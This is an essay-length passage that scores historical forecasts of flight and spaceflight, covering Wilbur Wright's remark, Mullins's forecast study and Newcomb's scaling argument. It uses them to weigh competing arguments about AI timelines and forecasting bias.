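# What the track record of early aviation and spaceflight forecasts says about AI timelines

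## Why forecasts of flight appear in arguments about AI timelines

For more than a century, engineers, scientists, journalists and government officials have published forecasts of whether a heavier-than-air machine could fly, when one would cross the Atlantic, and when people would reach the Moon and Mars. Most of the dates they named have passed, so we can check the forecasts against what happened. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often do this, and they draw opposite lessons. Some point out that respected experts thought the aeroplane was impossible, or decades away, almost until it flew. Others recall that around the time of the Moon landing, respected experts expected lunar bases and people on Mars, neither of which has happened.

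Both groups are arguing about AI timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. It is most useful when it gives probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. The forecaster's median date is the year at the 50% mark, here 2040. For a panel, the median date is the middle answer. The arguments are mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system that took over most of the paid work in a modern economy would qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not, because offices and factories carried on as before. Many writers instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. AGI is defined by a machine's abilities rather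 than its effect on the world, and this difference matters a good deal when AI is compared with flight.

The track record of AI forecasts offers little guidance. Armstrong and Sotala, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older ones that had already failed. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reported that published forecasts of human-level AI clustered around 2040 to 2050. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus for the first general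 AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that.

As of late 2026, the forecasters with the shortest timelines expect very capable AI within a few years at most. One of them, the AI Futures Project, estimated in 2026 that the extra speed AI gives programmers was doubling about every five months.

Nobody can score a forecast about AI timelines until the predicted AI arrives or the predicted date passes. The outcomes of flight forecasts are already known, and this report scores those forecasts against six events.

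| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First powered, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine (Orville and Wilbur Wright) | December 1903 |
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic (John Alcock and Arthur Brown) | June 1919 |
| First artificial satellite (Sputnik 1) | October 1957 |
| First person in orbit (Yuri Gagarin) | April 1961 |
| First people on the Moon (Apollo 11) | July 1969 |
| First people on Mars | Not yet, as of December 2026 |

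Less than 66 years separate the Wrights' first flight from the Moon landing. Another 57 have gone by since, without a landing on Mars.

### "Decades away", five years before

The best-known use of the aeroplane as a warning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed to start when it was closer. He replied that no event would make it clear when that time had come. Key technologies, he wrote, very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, to the public, to most scientists, and even to scientists in the inner circle.

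Yudkowsky's two main examples are forecasts by insiders. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped to achieve it two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. (Yudkowsky believes that Fermi also said "fifty years" in 1940, but says he has lost the citation.) He argues that if even these two could not foresee what they were about to achieve, other people had little chance of doing so.

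Yudkowsky argues that people say an invention is "fifty years" away when they don't see how to build it, and that this feels the same whether the invention is fifty years off or two. Such a forecast therefore carries almost no information about the date. He does not treat it as a sign that the invention is about to arrive, since people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. Suppose, for illustration, that experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when an invention is fifty years off and 80% of the time when it is five years off. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then heard an expert say "decades away", should raise the probability of the longer wait from 50% to only 53%.

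Yudkowsky argues that experts are so uninformative partly because the date depends on what the most knowledgeable people know, while nearly everyone judges by what they themselves know. Three months before Fermi built a reactor, he no longer thought it was a remote prospect, because by then he was receiving all the results and saw how to do it. A physicist outside the project might still have said it was fifty years away. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that anyone can often confidently forecast timing more than a year or two ahead.

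He also thinks that experts judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. In machine learning, he estimated, one graduate student could do in a week what had been at the limit of the whole field about five years before. Experts who base their forecasts on how hard the work feels today don't account for better tools.

Yudkowsky had tried this out on a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. The forecast held, but probably by a smaller margin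 than the panelist had expected. This is one anecdote about a panel caught off guard, but the question is fair, because a person who can rule out AGI for decades should be able to rule out something much smaller for two years.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group was asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its median answer was 44 years away. A different group was asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same question, and its median answer was 121 years away. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that the researchers had no model behind their numbers. A reader on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, gave the milder explanation that the second group had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, each harder than the last, and may have pushed the final date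 out to stay consistent. Even so, a median date that shifts by 77 years depending on how the questions are asked is a weak basis for policy.

### What the anecdotes can prove

Fermi's 90% forecast about uranium was wrong, but a single miss at that confidence cannot show that he was overconfident. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely will not come true. To judge whether Fermi was overconfident, we would need his other forecasts too.

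Another LessWrong reader used a twenty-sided die to show a similar problem with the Wilbur Wright example. Someone rolling the die until it shows a 1 is always right to expect twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, an invention with a steady 2% chance of arriving each year is always fifty years away on average, yet it has about a 4% chance of arriving within the next two. An inventor who says "fifty years" under those conditions and succeeds in two has been lucky but made no error. People quote forecasts like his and leave out any "fifty years" forecast from 1853, which would have been exactly right.

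This reply defends the forecaster, but Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds, since the person rolling the die gets no warning either. The reply does undermine any inference that experts are biased towards late dates. MIRI does not claim that the errors are all in one direction. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* pairs Wilbur's estimate of fifty years with fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty years, and concludes that scientists judge whether a technology is feasible far better than they judge when it will come. But MIRI also says that it would be surprised if superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, were still more than twenty years off. The history of flight cannot support that confidence, which MIRI bases on the recent pace of AI and the money and people now working on it. MIRI concedes that it has no formal method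 for calculating a year.

The anecdote has also changed in retelling. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives Wilbur's figure as "a thousand years" and pairs it with the figure of a million years from a 1903 *New York Times* editorial.

### Grace's reply

Unlike the odds of a dice roll, the odds of a real invention may change over time. If evidence builds up as the work advances, the expected wait should shrink, and a forecaster who still says "fifty years" in the final year has missed something. Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey of 352 researchers, disagreed with Yudkowsky on similar grounds. She forcefully agreed with about half of his essay, but not with his account of fire alarms or his belief that things would look much the same until AGI arrived.

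Yudkowsky based his fire alarm analogy on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire, and that an alarm makes it respectable to leave. He argued that no such moment will ever come for AI. Grace replied that such moments are rare in fires too. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rings, and the person sitting with actors still doesn't leave.

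She thinks that people usually respond to danger gradually. For example, one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Societies have begun to address several risks this way, without any single alarm. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists, spread despite opposition from colleagues, and led to the Asilomar conference. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to national bans on ozone-depleting chemicals, but only because smaller groups were already worried and had investigated.

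Grace does not discuss Wright or Fermi, so her reply leaves the historical claim unchallenged, but her view suggests a way to test it. If Yudkowsky is right, informed people's forecasts in the five years before 1903 should look much like those of a generation earlier, whereas they should have shortened if evidence was building in a way that people could read. The two views are closer than they first appear, because Yudkowsky allows that very near the end the signs might become so blatant that cautious people would venture "fifteen years" or even "ten". The Metaculus dates, which moved sixteen years closer between 2021 and 2023, fit Grace's view that evidence accumulates, but they may also fit Yudkowsky's description of the final years.

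### The bases that never came

Maciej Cegłowski drew the opposite lesson from a different expert in his Idle Words talk *Web Design* (2014), where he asked his audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965. The engineer was born at about the time of the first powered flights. Airliners flew at 170 kilometres an hour in his boyhood; the DC-3 of the 1930s reached 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s 480, and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s nearly 1,000. Astronauts were in orbit, practising for Moon missions. Boeing had assigned its best people to a supersonic airliner that would fly at almost three times the speed of sound, and regarded the 747 as a stopgap that would end up carrying freight. Pan Am had a waiting list of more than 90,000 names for flights to the Moon.

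Cegłowski said this man would expect the world of 2014 to have Moon bases, perhaps a Mars base, and supersonic travel between any two cities. He would instead find the Boeing 787, which looks like a 707 and flies slightly slower. Engineers could build faster aircraft. Concorde carried passengers for a quarter of a century, and the SR-71 flew at three times the speed of sound for longer than that. Cegłowski argues that airliners did not get faster because each gain in speed cost more than the one before, sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer turned people against supersonic airliners, and very few travellers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six, so existing airliners were good enough.

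Cegłowski was writing about computing in general. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the internet of 2014, a forecast with 34 years still to run. Others have since applied the comparison to AI. Ewan Morrison (2025), in an essay for the magazine *UnHerd*, lists Concorde and the lunar bases among the promised futures that faded, and blames the loss of the bases on money. Cegłowski's diagnosis is different, and the difference matters. If a government stopped paying, the forecasters misjudged politics and may have been right about rockets, whereas if nobody had a use for the product, more money would only have delayed the end. MIRI argues that AI already has tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of researchers committed to it, and that companies will try other methods if the present ones stall. Apollo also had enormous funding, but it came from a single customer.

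People who expect AI progress to slow often say that every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander grants that this is technically true and gives the airspeed record as an example. His title is a warning against taking comfort from this, and the warning has some merit, because a curve that must eventually flatten may still have most of its climb ahead.

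### Which past cases resemble AI

Both camps are choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate or a typical error. For example, someone estimating how late a new rocket will be might look up the last twenty new rockets, find a median delay of three years, and start from there. Yudkowsky uses the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, which arrived, and Cegłowski uses the supersonic airliner and the Moon base, which stalled, so their choice of cases determined their conclusions.

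The cases also differ because the Wright brothers needed to make one machine fly once in 1903, while a Moon base needs someone with a reason to keep paying for launches year after year. Experts may well be too pessimistic about first demonstrations and too optimistic about what follows them, in which case the two lessons don't conflict. AGI, as a capability that someone might demonstrate on a particular day, looks more like the Wrights' problem. Transformative AI requires both the capability and its spread through the economy, so both kinds of error could affect forecasts of its date.

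The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, makes much the same separation. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and he has promised to mark them every year until 2050. He distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the world economy, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming they are all the same. After eight years, he judged that his predictions had done well but were a little too optimistic overall. His predictions about SpaceX were more cautious than its chief executive's but still too hopeful, as the company's giant Starship rocket had not reached orbit by the start of 2026. He had made no specific prediction about the older Falcon 9 and did not foresee its growth from 46 launches to 582 over the same period.

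## How an old forecast is scored

Rodney Brooks gave his predictions dates so that he could score them later. Few people who forecast flight did this, so anyone scoring their forecasts must first make several decisions, each of which can change the result.

Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark, for example, survives in more than one wording. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled telling his brother that "men would not fly for 50 years". Time magazine has "Don't think men will fly for a thousand years", the figure Yudkowsky and Soares also use. One version puts the first flight in 1951 and the other in 2901. The 1908 version is better to score because it comes from Wilbur himself, although he was recalling a private conversation from seven years earlier.

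The scorer must then settle what event and date the forecaster had in mind. Wilbur must have meant powered, controlled flight when he said "fly", because he had just been testing a glider, and balloons had carried people for more than a century. The date is less clear. Taken literally, "not for 50 years" only rules out flight before 1951, so the remark would have been correct if the first aeroplane had flown in 1990. But most people who quote it treat 1951 as Wilbur's estimate, and the calculations here use that date too.

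It remains to find out whether the event happened, and when. The Wrights flew in December 1903, which gives these results:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Wilbur Wright's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Actual date minus forecast date | 1903 − 1951 = −48 years |
| Absolute error | Signed error without its plus or minus sign | 48 years |
| Error ratio | Actual waiting time divided by forecast waiting time | 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 |

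A negative signed error or an error ratio below 1 means that the event came sooner than forecast. For the "thousand years" version, the signed error would be −998 years and the ratio 0.002.

Signed errors show bias, and absolute errors show how large the mistakes usually are. If one event comes ten years early and another ten years late, the average signed error is zero but the average absolute error is ten years. The error ratio accounts for the forecast horizon. A five-year delay doubles the wait for an event forecast five years ahead, so the ratio is 2. For an event forecast fifty years ahead, the same delay gives a ratio of 1.1.

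An ordinary average of the ratios can mislead, because an early event can only score between 0 and 1, while a late one can score any number above 1. Suppose one event takes half as long as forecast and another takes twice as long. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster tends to expect things too soon. The geometric mean (here, the square root of 0.5 × 2) is 1, which correctly shows no tendency in either direction. The median also works for a larger set.

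### Mullins's study of long-range forecasts

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, an engineer at the analysis firm Bryce Space and Technology, scored several hundred forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy, which reads long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund, commissioned the study to learn which kinds to trust.

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, and Mullins dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts. The remaining 16 include Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which contains the forecasts of a RAND Corporation panel, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967). They also include two NASA forecasts of space technology from the 1970s and reports on population, farming, energy, climate and the world economy.

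From these, Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and judged 761 of them clear enough to assess. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of those, usually by finding at least two independent sources. Mullins then removed 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistical analysis.

Much of the work was deciding what the forecasters had meant. The team used a dictionary of vague phrases, in which "soon" meant one to five years and "a few" meant three. They treated statements with "will" or "probably" as firm forecasts and didn't count those with "may" or "could" as forecasts. Even so, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

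Two of NASA's forecasts from 1975 show how much can depend on these decisions. One was that satellites would send data at more than a gigabit per second between 1975 and 2000. A satellite first did this in 2010. Mullins measured errors from the middle of a forecast's range, here 1987.5, which made the event 22.5 years late. Measured from the end of the range, it was 10 years late. The other was that by 2000 the United States could have reusable heavy rockets that landed vertically and reached orbit cheaply. In 2018 the researchers found that such a rocket existed but had not been shown to be cheap, so they recorded that the event had not happened.

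Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. In other words, the error ratio had to be between 0.7 and 1.3. Wilbur's remark would have been a success if the first flight had come between 1936 and 1966. If forecasters gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

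| Method | Forecasts verified | Success rate | Forecasts with a dated event | Mean absolute error (years) | Mean signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods together | 7 | 100% | 7 | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 52 | 5.4 | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 25 | 7.3 | −0.4 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 63 | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 64 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
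| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 19 | 10.1 | −6.3 |
| Analysis of other sources | 8 | 13% | 6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Mullins concluded that both kinds of trend analysis beat expert opinion, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND panel, and all of the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on farming to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. The gap between trends and experts may therefore come as much from the documents and their subjects as from the methods. The population of a city, for example, is easier to forecast than a new kind of spacecraft.

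The success rate was similar at all horizons, at 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. But the success rule allows more error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counts as a success if the event happens in any of seven years, compared with 19 for a thirty-year forecast.

Mullins's estimate of what a random guess would achieve shows how much this helps. It assumes that the event must happen within a 59-year period and is equally likely in each year. A guess would then succeed 12% of the time at ten years (7 ÷ 59) and 32% of the time at thirty (19 ÷ 59). Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while forecasts of more than twenty years did little better, so forecasting further ahead probably did reduce accuracy.

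Guessing would score an estimated 21%, averaged over all horizons. Mullins reported that every method did better than this, although expert opinion scored only 17% without the 12 extreme cases. The statistical test treated each method as at least as good as guessing unless there was strong evidence that it was worse. With so few expert forecasts, there was no such evidence, but that does not show that the experts did better than guessing.

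Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, but in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he found its results difficult to learn from. In a footnote on the Open Philanthropy page, he objects that Mullins read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which many of them were not. In 1975 NASA forecast which large antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong, with an error of 13 years. Kahn and Wiener forecast that Africa's population would grow by 2.7% a year from 1965 to 2000. This was about right, and Mullins gave it an error of zero years, although the forecast described no event that could be dated. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks others could score its forecasts again by a different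 method.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Mullins also found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, which would mean that long-range forecasters have no general bias. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) had reported the same balance. If it also held for flight and space, neither the doubters nor the predicted Moon bases would be strong evidence that forecasts tend to err in one direction.

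Calculating a signed error requires the date the event occurred. Mullins's average error excludes every forecast whose event had not happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts had a dated event. The other 187 (44%) could lower a method's success rate but did not affect its average error.

The RAND panel expected a worldwide system of relay satellites by 1984. One was working in 1969, which gives a signed error of −15 years. The panel also expected a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, and Mullins recorded these as failures with no error in years. Expert opinion has an average signed error of −6.3 years, which makes the experts look too pessimistic. But that average covers only 19 of 58 forecasts and leaves out the Moon base and the Mars landing.

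Suppose someone in 1960 predicted that five inventions would appear in 1980, and by 2026 three of them had appeared.

| Invention | Year it appeared | Signed error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1972 | −8 years | 0.6 |
| B | 1976 | −4 years | 0.8 |
| C | 1992 | +12 years | 1.6 |
| D | Not yet | More than +46 years | More than 3.3 |
| E | Not yet | More than +46 years | More than 3.3 |

If we leave out D and E, the average signed error is zero and the median is −4 years, so the forecaster seems unbiased or slightly pessimistic. With all five included, the median is +12 years, and the average must be more than +18 years even if D and E both appear tomorrow.

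Forecasts like D and E are censored, meaning we know only their minimum error, but a scorer can still use them. The median of the five is exact because D and E will come after C whatever happens. If more than half of the inventions were still missing, the median would be only a minimum. By December 2026, RAND's Moon base was at least 42 years late. Its error ratio was at least 3.1, because the panel expected a wait of 20 years and 62 had passed.

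Not all 187 forecasts without an error value were too optimistic about technology. One was that Japan would have 133 million people in 2000, a figure its population has never reached. Mullins also removed 12 extreme cases, and the event came earlier than forecast in nine of them and later in three. In five of those nine, however, the event had happened before anyone made the forecast. The RAND panel forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, and the researchers pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942. The score in a case like this depends more on how the researchers read the forecast than on whether the panel was pessimistic.

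The even balance between early and late therefore covers only events that happened, and it includes some statements that were not really forecasts of a date. It can't show whether people who forecast new technology expect it too soon.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If someone collects forecasts made in 2021 for AI achievements in 2040 and scores only the achievements AI has already reached, all of them will have come early, even if most of the others turn out to be decades late. A fairer test would wait until after 2040 and score every forecast.

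### What to do without probabilities

Knowing how far off every forecast was isn't enough to judge whether forecasters were well calibrated, because that requires probabilities and most old forecasts don't state any. Muehlhauser points out that if half of someone's predictions come true, their calibration is very good if they were 50% confident in each and very bad if they were 90% confident. Wilbur Wright, for example, forecast a specific number of years but didn't say how sure he was.

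Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities because people mean very different things by them. Open Philanthropy repeats an example from a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

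Mullins's dictionary avoids the problem by treating "probably" as "will", but this loses the forecaster's doubt. Someone who says "probably" to mean 70% and is right seven times out of ten is calibrated, yet under Mullins's rules the other three forecasts count as failures.

The spread of an expert panel's answers can partly substitute for a probability. The quartile range holds the middle half of the answers, so a quarter of the panel expects the event before the range and a quarter expects it after the range or never. If the spread measures uncertainty well, about half of the events should happen inside their ranges, a quarter before and a quarter after.

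If a panel gave date ranges for 20 events, we would expect about five to happen before their ranges, ten inside them and five after. If two happened before, six happened inside, and twelve had not happened when their ranges ended, the panel had expected events too soon and its ranges had missed too many of the outcomes. Censored forecasts cause less trouble here than with signed errors, because an event that has not happened by the end of its range is late whether it comes next year or never.

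A quartile range measures how much people disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If fifty experts all answer 1985, the range has no width, even if each would have been only slightly surprised by 2005. Some panels also show their members the group's answers and ask them to think again, which may bring the answers closer together without anyone learning more about the event. Ranges that miss the actual date too often are therefore evidence that the panel's agreement was misleading, but they can't prove that any one member was overconfident.

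### Why people remember some forecasts

All of this assumes that the scorer has a fair set of forecasts. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible rest on a few examples chosen to support one side, either forecasts that now look wise or embarrassing failures.

Lists of failed aviation forecasts are common. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Lord Kelvin's statement that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, the *New York Times* estimate that flight would take one to ten million years, and Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years. Such a list can show that well-informed people sometimes made huge mistakes, but because it leaves out everyone who was right, it would look the same whether 5% or 95% of the forecasters of the time had been wrong.

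Wilbur's remark might never have become public if it had been accurate. He told the story seven years later, while accepting a gold medal for flying, and added that he had avoided making predictions ever since. If he had never flown, he would not have received the medal or given the speech, and there would probably be no record of what he said to his brother in 1901.

It is also easier to notice when someone wrongly called an invention impossible than when someone wrongly expected one. When an aeroplane flies, everyone who said it couldn't is proved wrong that day, which makes a good story. The forecast of a Moon base by 1984 failed when the year ended without one. Collections of famous quotations may therefore include too many people who doubted an invention and too few who expected one that never came. Retelling can also exaggerate the doubters' mistakes, as it did with Wilbur's "thousand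 years".

The best protection is to choose a document before looking at how its forecasts turned out, and then score all of them. Mullins came close to this by taking as many forecasts as possible from each document, whether they looked clever or foolish. But the team could not establish the outcome of 43% of the forecasts it had judged clear enough to assess, and those may differ from the rest. The documents were also not a random sample, because Open Philanthropy preferred works whose writers had made a serious effort and seemed to know how hard long-range forecasting is. Less careful forecasters may well have done worse.

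## Arguments that flight and spaceflight were impossible

Most of the famous doubters gave no date, so we can't calculate a signed error for them. But many gave reasons, and we can check each premise.

People who called flight "impossible" could mean several things. Some thought a law of nature ruled it out. Some thought nobody could build the machine with the materials and engines of the day, though a later invention might change that. Others thought engineers might manage it but that it would never be worth the money.

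### Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made the fullest case. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), set out most of it. He returned to the subject in *The Independent* in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, and reprinted that article with changes in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*. Together, the articles argue as follows:

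1. An aeroplane stays up only because air pushes on its wings.
2. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four.
3. Each enlargement therefore makes flight harder, and the smallest possible machine will fly first.
4. A useful machine must carry a man, who weighs more than any flying bird, and an engine much cruder than muscle.
5. No known material is light and strong enough to make up the difference.

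He concluded that carrying even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb illustrated the argument with an inventor whose machine fits in a watch-case and can carry a button around a room. A copy twice as long, wide and thick weighs eight times as much, but it may lift only two or three buttons, and never more than four. Alexander Graham Bell had replied that a designer could change the model and in effect combine many small machines. Newcomb accepted this but asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand of them, a problem the Wrights avoided by using just two wings, one above the other.

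Newcomb's premise about materials was wrong. He wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium nearly meets the weight condition, at about 1.1 tonnes, and an 1860 *Scientific American* article quoted in Great Aviation Quotes recommends it for flying machines. Such a thin sheet would still bend, but a wing doesn't have to be a rigid sheet. The Wrights stretched cotton cloth over wooden ribs and braced the frame with wire. Their wings also had less than an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

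Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would drop like a dead weight, and that any engine failure would be fatal. He pointed out that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes, and that nobody would travel by steamship if it sank instead. The Experimental Aircraft Association's article *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* describes controlled glider flights by Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute's team in the 1890s. Those pilots landed without engines, but Newcomb's 1901 article does not mention gliders.

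Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quotes him as claiming to have shown, as completely as any physical fact could be shown, that people could not fly long distances with known materials, machines and forces. He was more careful in the 1901 and 1903 articles, where he declined to answer yes or no and wrote that the weight of a man "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle".

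Newcomb also left room for new physics, such as control over gravity. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in 1903 that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 book, he changed this to "not impossible". He had grown more cautious in the three years after the Wrights' first flight, which few people had witnessed and many doubted. In October 1908, *The Limits of Flight*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported that he still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

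### Why a larger machine can still fly

Newcomb was right that weight grows faster than wing area, but his sum about the buttons assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. The usual formula for the lift on a wing shows why this matters:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A simple curved wing can reach a coefficient of about 1 before the smooth flow of air over it breaks down.

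The 1903 Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, had 47 square metres of wing and moved through the air at about 14 metres per second. It needed 3,330 newtons of lift to stay up (340 × 9.8). With a lift coefficient of 1, its wings would have produced about 5,660 newtons (½ × 1.23 × 14² × 47), so it needed a coefficient of only about 0.6.

Suppose we now double every dimension and keep the same design and coefficient:

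| | 1903 Flyer | Doubled Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 340 kg | 2,720 kg |
| Wing area | 47 m² | 188 m² |
| Weight per square metre of wing | 7.2 kg | 14.5 kg |
| Speed needed to stay up | 14 m/s | 20 m/s |

Each square metre of wing must carry twice the weight. Because lift rises with the square of speed, the larger machine can carry it by flying 1.4 times as fast.

The extra speed takes more power. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the doubled Flyer needs about eleven times the power (8 × 1.4), while Newcomb expected doubling the engine's size to give less than eight times the power. So for a given design and type of engine, there is a size above which the machine can't fly. Newcomb had found a real limit, but he never worked out whether a machine carrying a man would exceed it. He only wrote that "we may well hesitate" to say that any size would do.

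In his 1903 article, he explained that a slightly tilted plane can carry any weight if it moves fast enough, and estimated that one ten feet square would need a speed of at most a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. He then argued that nobody could land at that speed. The Flyer had five times that wing area and flew at about 46 feet per second.

Evidence from animals had been in print for decades. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) reported a comparison by M. de Lucy, of Paris, of different animals' wing area relative to their weight. If flying animals were all scaled copies of one another, an animal eight times as heavy as another would have half as much wing area per kilogram. More generally, the lighter animal would have more wing area per kilogram by a factor equal to the cube root of the ratio of their weights.

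| Lighter and heavier animal | Weight ratio | Lighter animal's advantage in wing area per unit of weight | Cube root of weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon and stork | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Sparrow and pigeon | 10 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Ladybird and stag-beetle | 150 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Sparrow and Australian crane | 339 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Gnat and stag-beetle | 460 | 14 | 7.7 |
| Gnat and pigeon | 97,000 | 40 | 46 |
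| Gnat and Australian crane | 3,000,000 | 140 | 144 |

Except for the gnat and the stag-beetle, the pairs are close to what Newcomb's law predicts, yet all these animals fly. The crane flies with 1/140 of the gnat's wing area per unit of weight.

Newcomb also argued from animals, pointing out that the condor is said to fly with difficulty after a large meal. Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history at the University of California, had already made a numerical argument of this kind in 1888, which Great Aviation Quotes reprints. He reasoned that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, that animals are far more effective than any machine we could hope to make, and that a flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. He took this as proof that flight was physically impossible. The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, fifteen times his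 limit. Le Conte mistakenly treated the largest birds as the limit for machines. A bird must flap, take off unaided, feed itself and breed with the same body, while the Flyer had fixed wings and a launching rail and only had to carry a man.

Chanute, an engineer who had studied flying machines for years and advised the Wrights, applied the same cube law in a paper he read on 30 December 1903. He concluded that aeroplanes would remain small and carry few passengers, which was a more reasonable use of the law than Newcomb's but still too strict. Chanute recognised that higher speeds would reduce the wing area needed, but thought the gain would be too small for heavy loads. He also thought aeroplanes could never carry enough fuel for long single journeys, but Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic less than sixteen years later.

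### Melville, Kelvin and the *New York Times*

Rear Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, argued from past failures. In the *North American Review* of December 1901, he wrote that no field had received "so much inventive seed" for so little return. He concluded that people were no nearer to commercial flight than when they first dreamed of flying (quoted in Futility Closet's *Unquote*, 2012). He also saw no basis for hoping that airships or aeroplanes would be useful weapons.

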